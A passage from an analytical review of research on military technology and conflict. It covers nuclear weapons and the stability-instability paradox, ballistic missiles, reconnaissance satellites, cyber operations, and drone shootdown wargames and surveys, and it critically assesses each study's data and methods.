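One of Rauchhaus's findings partly survived. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in mixed pairs, though not more war. They considered two explanations:

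- **A shield.** The nuclear-armed state can now challenge stronger opponents that used to deter it.
- **Wider interests.** The state takes a larger role in the world and comes into conflict with states it had not fought before.

The first explanation predicts new aggression against more powerful states, and the second predicts disputes with new opponents. Their evidence fitted the second. If Iran acquired nuclear weapons, for example, they would expect it to have disputes with new adversaries in the region rather than more conflict with old enemies such as Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

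Even if the pattern is real, nuclear weapons may not have caused the state's interests to widen. The United States and the Soviet Union became global powers at about the time they became nuclear ones, and would probably have acquired new opponents anyway.

### Which pairs belong in the comparison

Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues that Bell and Miller's result for mixed pairs depends on their decisions to include every pair of states in the world and to pool the data. Pooling meant comparing different pairs as if the model's variables captured all the relevant differences between them.

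Bailo and Goldsmith score each dyad-year from 0 for no dispute to 6 for the most serious conflict, based on hostility levels and deaths.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Dyad-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| Mixed | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs of nuclear-armed states appear about 25 times as prone to conflict as non-nuclear pairs, partly because most non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have almost nothing to fight about and would have little more if both built nuclear weapons. Including such pairs makes the non-nuclear group look more peaceful than states with more to fight about would be without nuclear weapons.

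Conflict is spread just as unevenly across the nuclear group's 44 pairs. Twenty-five of them, including Britain and France, had none. Five pairs account for about 85 percent of the group's total score, and India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter. An average for nuclear pairs therefore mostly reflects a few rivalries.

When Suh used other methods to control for differences between pairs of states, the emboldening effect was no longer robust. Suh also found that states were less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a dispute. An analysis that records only whether a pair had a dispute can miss this, because if a state starts more disputes but is targeted in fewer, the total may not change. A directed data set counts the disputes a state starts separately from those in which it is the target.

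Beardsley and Asal's *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (2009) had found something similar in the International Crisis Behavior data. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in using violence, but the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Even so, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it already had nuclear weapons.

The drop in attacks may also look larger than it is if researchers compare a state with itself before and after it acquires the weapons. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison 2012) found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to a nuclear weapon, then falls once it has one, as the theory of shifting power predicts. The last years before acquisition are therefore a poor baseline. Suppose a state's yearly risk of attack is 4 percent before it starts a programme, 8 percent during the programme and 3 percent once it has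 the weapons. The final risk is less than half the risk during the programme, but only a quarter lower than the risk before it.

Suh has also questioned the usual yes-or-no measure of nuclear status, because a state that can build a warhead may be unable to deliver it to a distant opponent. Using data on delivery systems, bases and distances from 1945 to 2010, Suh found that how robust several earlier results were depended on the measure used.

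### Explaining who builds the weapons

Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, addressed the selection problem by using instrumental variables for the decision to build nuclear weapons. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but had little effect on whether it fought.

*Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* explains its findings by arguing that other governments give a newly nuclear state more influence without a fight. Diplomatic status provides some of the separate evidence this explanation needs, though an embassy is a much smaller concession than territory. A later rerun of the paper's code, listed in FORRT's record for the paper, gave the same estimate for diplomatic recognition but did not test whether it held under other assumptions.

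The finding on disputes is only as reliable as its instruments. A state's industry, wealth or technical skill would be a poor instrument, because it could also affect conflict directly. Kroenig and Trager (2015) looked for instruments for a related problem in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* and concluded that none were suitable.

### A 950 percent increase from a few pairs

Kroenig and Trager's unpublished draft compares nuclear pairs only with one another. They argue that the paradox depends on how stable the nuclear balance is, not on whether states have the weapons, so comparisons with non-nuclear pairs cannot test it.

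In an illustration of their model, state A holds half of a territory worth 1. A would win a conventional war with probability 0.7 and would lose 0.1 from fighting, so war is worth 0.6 to A, more than the 0.5 it holds. A will attack if it expects the war to stay conventional.

Now suppose that a nuclear first strike by A would win the war with probability b, and that retaliation with any weapons the strike missed would reduce A's expected payoff by 5 × (1 − b). If b is 0.5, A's expected payoff from a first strike is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. A would not launch one, and if the same is true of its opponent, A can start a conventional war without expecting it to turn nuclear. If b is 0.95, the expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, which is more than A would get from the conventional war. Both sides then expect any war to turn nuclear, so A does not try to take the territory.

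To test this, Kroenig and Trager call a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Their data run from 1950 to 1992:

| | Dyad-years | With a dispute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 306 | 32 | 10% |
| Unstable | 318 | 14 | 4% |

In these raw counts, disputes are about 2.4 times as common in stable pairs. The 950 percent figure comes from a regression that controls for distance, relative power, democracy, trade and the time since the last dispute. For a pair that is average on all of these, stability raises the estimated chance of a dispute from 0.05 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The 95 percent intervals run from almost zero to 0.4 percent for an unstable pair and from almost zero to 3.4 percent for a stable one. The regression is fairly strong evidence that stable pairs had more disputes, but it gives very little information about how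 many times more.

The sample contains only nine nuclear-armed states, which can form at most 36 pairs. According to Kroenig and Trager's list of which states could reach which others, at most eleven pairs were ever stable: the ten formed by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, plus India and Pakistan from 1990. Every pair that includes Israel or South Africa counts as unstable, because neither could reach any other nuclear-armed state. The comparison is therefore partly between pairs of major powers with worldwide interests and pairs such as South Africa and China, which had little reason to clash whatever their arsenals.

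Kroenig and Trager tried to rule out the possibility that hostile pairs simply invest more in secure arsenals. When they dropped the two main nuclear rivalries, the United States with the Soviet Union and India with Pakistan, the link between stability and disputes remained significant, but the coefficient fell from 1.05 to 0.32. (The draft lists 624 dyad-years both with and without these rivalries, which is presumably a misprint.)

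The 624 dyad-years are also not independent observations. The same pairs recur year after year, and a change in American policy can affect all eight pairs that include the United States. Kroenig and Trager's standard errors allow for repeated pairs but not for different pairs that share a state. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) corrects for both in a classic study of disputes with 146 states. Some standard errors become about ten times as large as with no correction, and considerably larger than with a correction for repeated pairs alone. With nine states, the uncertainty is even harder to estimate.

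A study of nuclear crises by Kroenig found that the state with the larger arsenal tended to prevail, but *Survivability Not Superiority* reports that this result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level when the uncertainty is calculated correctly.

### Three rivalries and their synthetic twins

Bailo and Goldsmith studied three rivalries individually rather than averaging over many pairs of states. For each rivalry, they estimated how it would have developed if the second state had not acquired nuclear weapons. No real pair is similar enough to serve as a comparison, so they used a method called synthetic control, which builds one from a weighted mixture of other pairs. They chose the mixture to match the rivalry's record of conflict before the second state acquired nuclear weapons.

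The synthetic India–Pakistan is weighted 56.5 percent Egypt–Israel, 32.4 percent Greece–Turkey and 10.6 percent Nicaragua–Costa Rica, with a very small share of Chile–Argentina. Its level of conflict stays reasonably close to that of the real pair until 1990, the study's date for Pakistan's nuclear capability. After that, conflict between the real India and Pakistan rises sharply, while the synthetic pair's level hardly changes.

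The other two rivalries do not fit the paradox. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the synthetic estimate after India acquired nuclear weapons in 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than the estimate after 2006. However, the data cover only four years of that period, and the estimate only roughly matches the actual level of conflict before it.

The India–Pakistan result has weaknesses too. Bailo and Goldsmith use a five-year average of their conflict score, which gives all wars with at least 1,000 deaths the same value. Because the Kargil War followed several years of smaller clashes, it produces a higher peak than the deadlier wars of 1965 and 1971. The method also counts any departure from the synthetic pair as an effect of nuclear weapons, although the insurgency in Kashmir had begun before 1990. Finally, scholars developed the theory partly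 by studying India and Pakistan, so a fit with this pair supports it less than a fit with a new case would.

Theorists disagree about why nuclear weapons would make limited conflict more likely. In Kroenig and Trager's model, conventional conflict becomes more likely when both sides are confident that it will not turn nuclear. Robert Powell's 2015 model, which Bailo and Goldsmith use to choose their cases, almost reverses this logic for a weaker but more determined state. The danger of nuclear war stops India from using its full conventional strength, so Pakistan can start limited fights that it would otherwise lose. More disputes over Kashmir could support either model, so the number of disputes alone can't show whether a safer nuclear balance would lead to more or fewer.

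### Conflict through others

Nuclear-armed states can also fight through allies and rebels, which the dispute data mostly miss.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, suggest that earlier studies got mixed results because they left out indirect conflict. They added a measure of it and found that it was significantly more likely between nuclear-armed states. This would fit a version of the stability-instability paradox in which nuclear weapons redirect conflict instead of increasing the number of direct disputes. It could also reflect who the nuclear powers are, since the United States and the Soviet Union had the money and worldwide alliances to fight through others with or without nuclear weapons.

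*Nuclear Opportunism* goes further, arguing from the conflicts of 2025 that nuclear weapons now encourage limited conventional wars, including wars between non-nuclear states with nuclear-armed backers. Those cases illustrate how this might happen, but they cannot show how many other conflicts nuclear weapons prevented.

### The studies side by side

The studies compare different pairs of states and count different kinds of conflict, so some of their results are compatible. For instance, nuclear-armed states could suffer fewer attacks but fight more often through proxies.

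| Study | Sample | Outcome | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | All pairs of states | Wars and lower-level disputes | Pooled regression | Nuclear pairs: far fewer wars, more low-level disputes. Mixed pairs: more of both |
| Gartzke and Jo | States with and without the weapons | Disputes and diplomatic status | Instruments for the decision to build | Higher status, little change in fighting |
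| Beardsley and Asal | Crises, 1945–2000 | Number of crises and violence in them | Corrections for two selection effects | Opponents more restrained, little change in the number of crises |
| Sobek and colleagues | Nuclear programmes, 1945–2001 | Start of militarized conflict | Comparison of stages of a programme | Risk of attack rises before acquisition, then falls |
| Bell and Miller | All pairs of states | Wars and lower-level disputes | Pooled regression, controlling for earlier conflict | Nuclear pairs: no significant difference. Mixed pairs: more low-level disputes |
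| Kroenig and Trager | Nuclear pairs, 1950–92 | Any dispute | Probit regression (similar to logistic) | More disputes when the balance is stable, size very uncertain |
| Bailo and Goldsmith | Three rivalries, data to 2010 | Conflict score | Synthetic control | More conflict in one of the three |
| Suh | Bell and Miller's data, reanalysed | Starting disputes and being a target | Alternatives to pooling all pairs | Emboldening fragile, deterrence robust |
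| Atwell and Logan | Pairs of states | Indirect conflict | Large statistical comparison | More indirect conflict between nuclear-armed states |

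## Missiles, satellites and cyber operations in statistical studies

Most new military technology is far less destructive than a nuclear weapon, and states use it much more often. Statistical studies of three such technologies have found different results. States with ballistic missiles start more international crises, pairs of states with reconnaissance satellites have fewer deadly disputes, and cyber operations seem to have little direct effect on the use of force. The studies count different kinds of conflict, which may explain some of the difference.

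### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns out early in its flight and then falls towards its target at thousands of miles per hour. Mettler and Reiter (2013), in *Ballistic Missiles and International Conflict*, tested the common belief that the spread of these missiles makes conflict more likely. They recorded which states had the missiles and studied all directed dyads (ordered pairs of states) from 1946 to 2007. They measured whether the first state in each pair, the challenger, started an international crisis against the second.

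A state with ballistic missiles was 266 percent more likely (3.66 times as likely) to start a crisis than a state without them, according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *Ballistic Missiles Make War More AND Less Likely*. Challengers were also 67 percent less likely to start a crisis against a state that had missiles. Mettler and Reiter point out that missiles get past defences more easily than aircraft do, put no crew at risk, and arrive fast enough that they might destroy an enemy's means of retaliation.

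These averages combine very different results for nuclear and non-nuclear states. Missiles made states more likely to start crises only among non-nuclear states, and deterred challengers only among nuclear ones. To see how much this matters, suppose that without missiles each of two states would start one crisis against the other every 1,000 years, and that the effects of the two states' missiles multiply.

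| Who has missiles | Crises in 1,000 years, using the averages | Crises in 1,000 years if missiles don't deter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One state | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Both states | 2.4 | 7.3 |

Based on the average estimates, two states that both acquire missiles have only slightly more crises than before, because deterrence nearly cancels the temptation to attack. If neither state has nuclear weapons, missiles still increase the temptation to attack but don't provide the deterrence. The last column uses the 266 percent figure for non-nuclear states, although their true figure could be higher or lower.

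In 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission, an American panel on missile threats, warned that ambitious regional powers wanted missiles and weapons of mass destruction to limit what the United States could do in their regions. The Diplomat describes the results as consistent with that warning. But if missiles deter only when nuclear states have them, the deterrence may come from the nuclear warheads, and conventional missiles alone might not deter outside intervention.

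The evidence on missile types is also mixed. Challengers were more reluctant to confront states with solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can launch with little notice, than states with liquid-fuelled ones. This suggests that missiles deter better when an enemy can't destroy them before launch. Yet missiles in silos or on submarines, which are also hard to destroy, deterred no better than others.

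Once a crisis had begun, it was less likely to escalate if the target had missiles. Whether the state that started the crisis had missiles made no difference.

### Crises are not disputes

The 266 percent figure does not mean that missiles multiply the number of militarized disputes by 3.66. *Dyadic Processes and International Crises* identified 766 pairs of states in crises from 1918 to 1994 and compared them with the dispute data. Conflicts that counted as both a crisis and a dispute were significantly more severe than those that counted as only one.

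Some of the crisis starts that Mettler and Reiter measure could therefore be escalations of existing disputes. Suppose a state without missiles starts 100 disputes, and 5 become crises. If it had missiles and started the same 100 disputes, but 18 became crises, it would start more than three times as many crises without starting any more disputes.

Missiles could also affect which events count as crises, because an event counts only if leaders believe they have limited time to respond. A missile that can arrive within minutes reduces that time, so leaders might see a crisis in a confrontation that would have seemed less urgent against an opponent with only aircraft.

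Missiles appeal to governments that already have enemies, so selection may also bias the results. Mettler and Reiter included control variables and tested for this bias, and report that it does not affect their findings. This is somewhat reassuring, but governments' private expectations of conflict are hard to capture in any such test.

Few other studies are available as a check. In *Missile Messages*, a George Washington University doctoral dissertation on conventionally armed missiles, Blanc (2019) notes that writers since the early 1990s have mostly discussed how to defend against missiles. Academic research has largely not examined whether owning them makes a state more likely to use force.

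### Reconnaissance satellites

Early and Gartzke studied high-casualty disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential aggressor or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. A large attack requires troops, fuel and vehicles to gather where a satellite can see them. The defender can prepare, and the attacker knows this in advance. Their Lowy Institute article uses the example of Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese attack depended on surprise that would be hard to achieve today. A state that expects to see an attack coming also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

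In the earlier example from the model of first-strike advantages, a state won 80 percent of the time when it struck first and 40 percent when its rival struck first, and no settlement was stable. If satellites give both sides enough warning to change those figures to 65 and 55 percent, a range of settlements 0.2 wide becomes stable.

Historical evidence supports part of this account for the most important pair of states, the United States and the Soviet Union. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that their satellites ended the severe lack of intelligence each side had faced early in the Cold War.

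The main statistical problem is that, for most of the Cold War, the finding for pairs with satellites on both sides depends on a single pair, the United States and the Soviet Union. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, only two states had spy satellites for all but a few years of that period. In a world of 150 states, two owners belong to 297 pairs with at least one owner, but they form only one pair in which both are owners. The United States and the Soviet Union also had the two largest nuclear arsenals.

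Satellite owners' wealth and power might explain the result. In the standard model, wealth and power do not make disputes rarer. But Bremer found that wars were less likely between advanced economies and when one side was overwhelmingly stronger, and deadly disputes may follow the same pattern. A superpower is overwhelmingly stronger than a small state whether or not it has satellites.

Researchers can control for wealth, power and nuclear weapons, but to do so they need states that have all three without satellites. Britain and France come close, although neither was as powerful as the superpowers. Because there are so few useful comparisons, the estimated effect of satellites depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

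Satellite ownership is also an imperfect measure of which states have access to satellite images. Wilson (2021) describes how news outlets in 1986 broadcast pictures of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster taken by an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one. Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but a yes-or-no measure of ownership would count it as having no access.

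The outcome measure also doesn't show whether satellites reduce deadly disputes by preventing disputes or by keeping them from becoming deadly. If 10 of 100 disputes would normally be deadly, satellites could cut the deadly ones to 5 by preventing half of the disputes of every kind, or by preventing none but keeping 5 from becoming deadly. The theory fits large attacks best. A patrol can fire across a border without a visible build-up, so satellites may do little to prevent minor disputes.

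Satellites spread mostly at the end of the study period or after it. According to Wilson, 38 countries had intelligence, reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites by 2018, which makes 703 pairs in which both countries had them. Early and Gartzke acknowledge that their study covered only about a decade of good commercial imagery, and they expected its spread to make major conventional conflicts even rarer.

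Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits that expectation poorly, because the armoured build-up on the border was apparent months earlier. Gartzke and Early, writing after the invasion, say that satellite images helped Ukrainian forces prepare their defences and made aggression less useful. Even so, an attacker that expects to win quickly may not think it needs surprise. One war does not refute a claim about averages, but it shows that openness alone does not always deter an attack.

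### Cyber operations between rivals

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. It might replace military force, accompany it or provoke it. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, looks like a replacement for Israeli air strikes. During Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, hackers took down Georgian government websites. Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, expected cyber operations to accompany force much more often than they replace it, because hackers cannot conquer territory and can rarely coerce a government on their own.

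Examples alone do not show which pattern is typical, so Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, collected all the cyber incidents they could find between rival states. They found 110 incidents and grouped them into 45 cyber disputes. Only 20 of 126 active rivalries had any cyber disputes. Most of the disputes were between states in the same region, and few did much harm. They see this as evidence of restraint.

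Their list can include only operations that somebody discovered and made public. If states hide their most ambitious operations best, the known operations will look milder than the hidden ones. In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion, the political scientist Paul Diehl called Valeriano and Maness's later book path-breaking but "far from definitive".

Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, combined a later cyber data set with the MID data to test how cyber and military conflict are related. They looked for cyber and military operations between rivals from 2000 to 2010 that happened together or one after the other. Usually, neither kind replaced, accompanied or led to the other.

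*Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) offers two reasons why cyber operations had not played a larger part in the war. The first is that hackers need time to find a weakness in a network and often have to start again after using it, so their work is hard to coordinate with a fast-moving military campaign. The second is that cyber operations are good for stealing secrets and influencing opinion, but seizing land or overthrowing a government still requires soldiers.

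Studies could easily miss a real link because there are so few known cases. Suppose rivals have a militarized dispute in 10 percent of years. Of 45 years with a cyber dispute, 4 or 5 would also contain a militarized dispute by coincidence. If cyber disputes doubled the risk, the expected number would be 9, and a standard test would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time.

Kostyuk and Gartzke found an indirect link between cyber and conventional conflict. As a country's internet access grows, the country has more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict, both as an initiator and as a target. They argue that information becomes more valuable relative to land in a connected economy, so states compete over information instead. They call this "indirect substitution" because internet access affects both kinds of conflict, but neither directly replaces the other.

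The explanation is plausible, but internet access tends to grow along with wealth, trade and education, any of which might change how states fight. It also rose almost everywhere between 2000 and 2010, so a model has to separate its effect from those of every other worldwide trend in that period. North Korea is an exception to the claim about initiators, since it has very little internet access but is one of the most active cyber attackers.

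### Cyber operations during wars

*Invisible Digital Front* (2017), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compares cyber attacks and fighting day by day in the wars in Ukraine and Syria. The Syrian data cover 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence by forces for and against the Assad government from 2011 to 2016. In both countries, cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers had trouble responding to events on the battlefield. The study examines the intensity of wars already under way, including a civil war, so it does not show whether cyber operations start disputes between states.

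Before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, some observers predicted that Russia would use cyber attacks instead of invading, and others expected a massive cyber attack alongside an invasion. Hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites in January, and on the day of the invasion an attack disabled large parts of a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. In late March, another attack reduced the national provider Ukrtelecom to 13 percent of its pre-war connectivity. Kostyuk and Gartzke judged the strategic effects minor and argued that Russia gained more by keeping Ukraine's networks running, because it could eavesdrop on them and its own troops communicated over them.

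The timing of the satellite attack suggests at least some coordination, and Kostyuk and Gartzke's review covered events only until early April 2022. *Strategic Interdependence* (Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the view that the two tools are independent. Using data on internet outages in the war from 2022 to 2023, it found that disruption was more likely during mobile offensives, while a static front gave both sides more reason to keep the internet working for coordination, intelligence and deception. Shelling and power cuts can also cause outages, so the pattern is evidence about decisions to disrupt the internet in general, and only partly about hacking.

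### Cyber operations in a crisis

Leaders who want to respond to a provocation without starting a war might choose a cyber operation as a mild alternative to force. In *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, Valeriano and Jensen argue that such operations can provide an "off-ramp" from a crisis. Governments can deny responsibility for them, they rarely kill anyone, and their effects tend to be limited and brief. Governments also have a reason to hold back their best tools, since an attack can reveal access they were using to spy.

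Some experimental evidence supports this. In earlier surveys by the same researchers, people responding to a simulated crisis more often than not chose cyber options to calm it. Valeriano and Jensen also cite a study in which Americans were less supportive of military retaliation for a cyber attack than for other attacks they considered about equally harmful.

Valeriano and Jensen also examine a real case, the dispute between the United States and Iran in the summer of 2019. They interpret an American cyber operation in that dispute as a limited strike meant to de-escalate, but accept that the case cannot rule out other reasons for the de-escalation. A president may choose a cyber operation because he has already decided to avoid war, in which case the operation did not cause the restraint.

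Valeriano and Jensen expect states to combine cyber operations with other measures, while Kostyuk and Gartzke find that cyber and military operations are mostly independent. The claims are partly compatible because these other measures include sanctions and diplomacy, which do not appear in the dispute data.

*Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a doctoral thesis, gives some evidence that states were more likely to make low-level threats or take minor military action after losing digital information to cyber theft. A bargain that avoided full-scale war also became more likely, which the thesis attributes to the two sides knowing more about each other. If this is right, cyber theft makes disputes more common but less likely to become wars. However, this is one student's result, and it conflicts with the finding that cyber and military operations are mostly independent.

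### Military technology as a whole

A researcher could study many technologies together by joining Hariri and Wingender's data on weapons adoption to the dispute data and asking whether countries with more advanced weapons start more disputes. The simplest version would compare the number of disputes each country starts in a year with its overall level of technology, controlling for wealth, type of government and army size.

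The selection problem would make a positive result hard to interpret, since the controls just listed do not measure hostility between particular states. A count by country also leaves out the opponent. If a country and its only rival adopt the same weapons, both countries' overall levels rise and neither gains an advantage, but the country's data look the same as if it had pulled ahead.

An overall index combines weapons that may have opposite effects. If half of them raised the number of disputes by 20 percent and the other half lowered it by the same amount, the average effect would be about zero. The index also leaves out satellites and most cyber tools.

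### Strike, observe or disrupt

Sorting the technologies by what they do gives a clearer pattern than an overall index can.

| Function | Effect on whether conflict starts | Effect on how serious it becomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike: ballistic missiles | Non-nuclear owners start more crises; challengers avoid nuclear states that have missiles | Less escalation if the target has missiles | The outcome is crises, and hostile states may be more likely to buy missiles |
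| Observe: reconnaissance satellites | Not measured separately | Fewer deadly disputes, especially if both sides have satellites | For most of the Cold War, only the superpowers owned them |
| Disrupt: cyber operations | Mostly no direct link between rivals; theft may provoke minor threats | Little effect on fighting in Ukraine and Syria | Few known cases, and secret operations are missing |

The pattern fits the theory reasonably well. Missiles let a state threaten damage without risking a crew, satellites remove surprise, and the damage from most cyber operations is too brief to change who would win a war. But each row covers only one technology, and the outcome measured changes along with the technology's function. A study of satellites and minor disputes might find no effect, or even an increase in disputes.

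The functions also overlap in practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, American satellites revealed a great deal about Iraq's forces and plans, and the United States used that information to attack. Iraq knew the satellites were overhead and still refused to leave Kuwait.

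## Drones in wargames, surveys and case studies

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. This time Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, bombed a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions on Turkey.

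In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make confrontations between states more frequent but less likely to escalate. Governments use drones more readily because no crew is at risk, and a state that loses one has less reason to retaliate. He also argues that drone attacks offend a target's honour less than crewed attacks, and that the intelligence drones collect can help governments avoid a larger clash.

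The Turkish cases fit this theory but don't prove it. By November, Turkey had already shot down one Russian aircraft, so Russia might have reacted more strongly to the second whether or not it had a crew. A better test would vary only whether the aircraft had a crew.

### The same shootdown with and without a crew

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg ran a wargame with 28 people who had US military experience. He divided them into seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

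In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia has a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. Katunia uses a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died.

| Number of teams that... | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
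|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery of wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference, the same three teams would have proposed strikes with either type. There are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven, so the chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. But the assignment was not entirely random. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), four people arrived without registering and formed their own team. Without that team, the chance would be 1 in 20 or 1 in 15, depending on which aircraft that team had.

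The players' discussions suggest why the teams differed. Those who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." After the loss of a crew, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off." But the teams were less united than their final plans suggest. One drone team first agreed to destroy the missile site and then settled for a show of force. In one of the crewed games, a cyber officer argued against immediate strikes until his teammates overruled him.

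Besides protesting, the drone teams between them proposed a show of force, a higher state of alert, fighter escorts and a threat to retaliate against future attacks. Under COW's rules, these would count as threats and displays of force, but the missile attack had already put the dispute at level 4. A study that used only the dispute's highest level would therefore miss the teams' restraint.

Nobody played Katunia, so the game measured the first response to a shootdown, not what would have followed. A strike on one missile site might have ended the crisis or started a war. The stakes were hypothetical, which may have made players more willing to take risks. The players also all had military backgrounds, whereas in a real crisis civilian leaders would probably make the final decision and might care more about public opinion.

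### Does the pilot have to die?

Every crew member died in the crewed version of the wargame, so the wargame cannot separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from that of losing lives. For his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 78 American officers and 1,609 members of the public about a similar shootdown in international airspace, and varied what happened to the pilot. Respondents could choose to do nothing, make a diplomatic protest, impose economic sanctions, stage a show of force or launch a limited airstrike on the missile site.

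| Aircraft and pilot | Officers who chose an airstrike | Officers who chose an airstrike or show of force | Public who chose an airstrike | Public who chose an airstrike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed, pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Crewed, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Crewed, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

The pilot's death accounts for much of the gap. Among officers, support for an airstrike was 25 percentage points lower if the pilot was rescued than if he died, and only another 11 points lower if the aircraft was a drone. The last two groups had 19 officers each, so the 11-point difference comes from six officers supporting a strike in one group and four in the other, which could easily be chance. The public sample, with about 400 people in each group, is stronger evidence that a crewed aircraft matters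 even when the pilot survives. Support for an airstrike there was half as high for a drone as for a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued. *Wargame of Drones* found the same pattern in a separate survey of 158 officers.

One officer in five would still bomb the missile site over the loss of a drone, which suggests that restraint is less certain than it appears in the wargame. If each of the four drone teams had a 21 percent chance of proposing a strike, there would be a 39 percent chance that none did.

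### More launches and more shootdowns

The lack of a pilot also makes people more willing to shoot down an aircraft. In another of Lin-Greenberg's experiments, an enemy attack aircraft approaches a coalition base in the Middle East and ignores radio calls. Half of the 78 officers read that it was a crewed Su-25 jet and half that it was a Shahed 129 drone. Asked for the strongest appropriate response, 20 of 39 chose to shoot down the drone, compared with 4 of 39 for the jet. The difference was smaller among the public, with 36 percent choosing to shoot down the drone and 9 percent the jet.

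A wargame with a similar intruder helps explain the result. Teams facing a crewed jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, defecting or unable to use the radio, while teams facing a drone were quicker to assume hostile intent. Some of their reasons were practical. Warning shots, for example, are little use against an aircraft with no pilot aboard to see them.

Officers were also more willing to launch a mission with drones. In a scenario where a rival state was developing chemical weapons, 63 percent would have sent drones to destroy the plant, 31 percent would have sent a crewed bomber, and 8 percent would have sent ground forces. All the officers read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and that the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the force.

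The public did not show this preference when asked whether to launch the mission. Support was 57 percent for drones, 52 percent for a bomber and 61 percent for ground forces, and these differences could be due to chance. In a larger survey that asked whether people approved of the government's plan, drones raised approval, but the likelihood of success mattered more. When success was likely, 77 percent approved of a drone mission and 61 percent approved of a crewed air mission. When it was unlikely, the figures were 40 and 20 percent.

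Iran's behaviour towards Pakistan in 2017 is consistent with the officers' answers. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but had rarely violated Pakistani airspace. As its drone fleet grew, it sent drones across the border several times in one year. Pakistan shot one down in June, and Iran made no public comment. The theory predicts this pattern of more incursions, a greater willingness to fire on them and little retaliation.

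### Cold War losses and Israeli strikes

During the Cold War, the United States flew both drones and crewed reconnaissance planes over or near communist states. Lin-Greenberg found that the United States generally refused to acknowledge losing a drone, even after an opponent paraded the wreckage. But when North Korea shot down a crewed plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilized forces on a large scale.

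That contrast is unusually sharp, because most crewed losses led to no more than an angry diplomatic message. Officials also chose which missions to give to drones, so the drone and crewed flights differed in more than whether a pilot was aboard. Officials often preferred drones for the most dangerous flights, which makes the restraint after drone losses more impressive, but they kept crewed planes for some missions because they doubted that a drone could collect the intelligence.

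The Soviet capture of the American pilot Gary Powers in 1960 led to the collapse of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg makes the plausible but untestable suggestion that the summit would very likely have continued if Powers's plane had been a drone, since both governments could have ignored the incident.

An Israeli case is harder to classify. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace and bombed the Iranian forces in Syria that it held responsible. During those strikes, Israel lost an F-16, apparently to a Syrian missile. Although the pilot survived, Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences. Alnajar, in a 2026 review of *The Remote Revolution*, cites this as one of the book's most elegant pieces of evidence that states respond strongly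 to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

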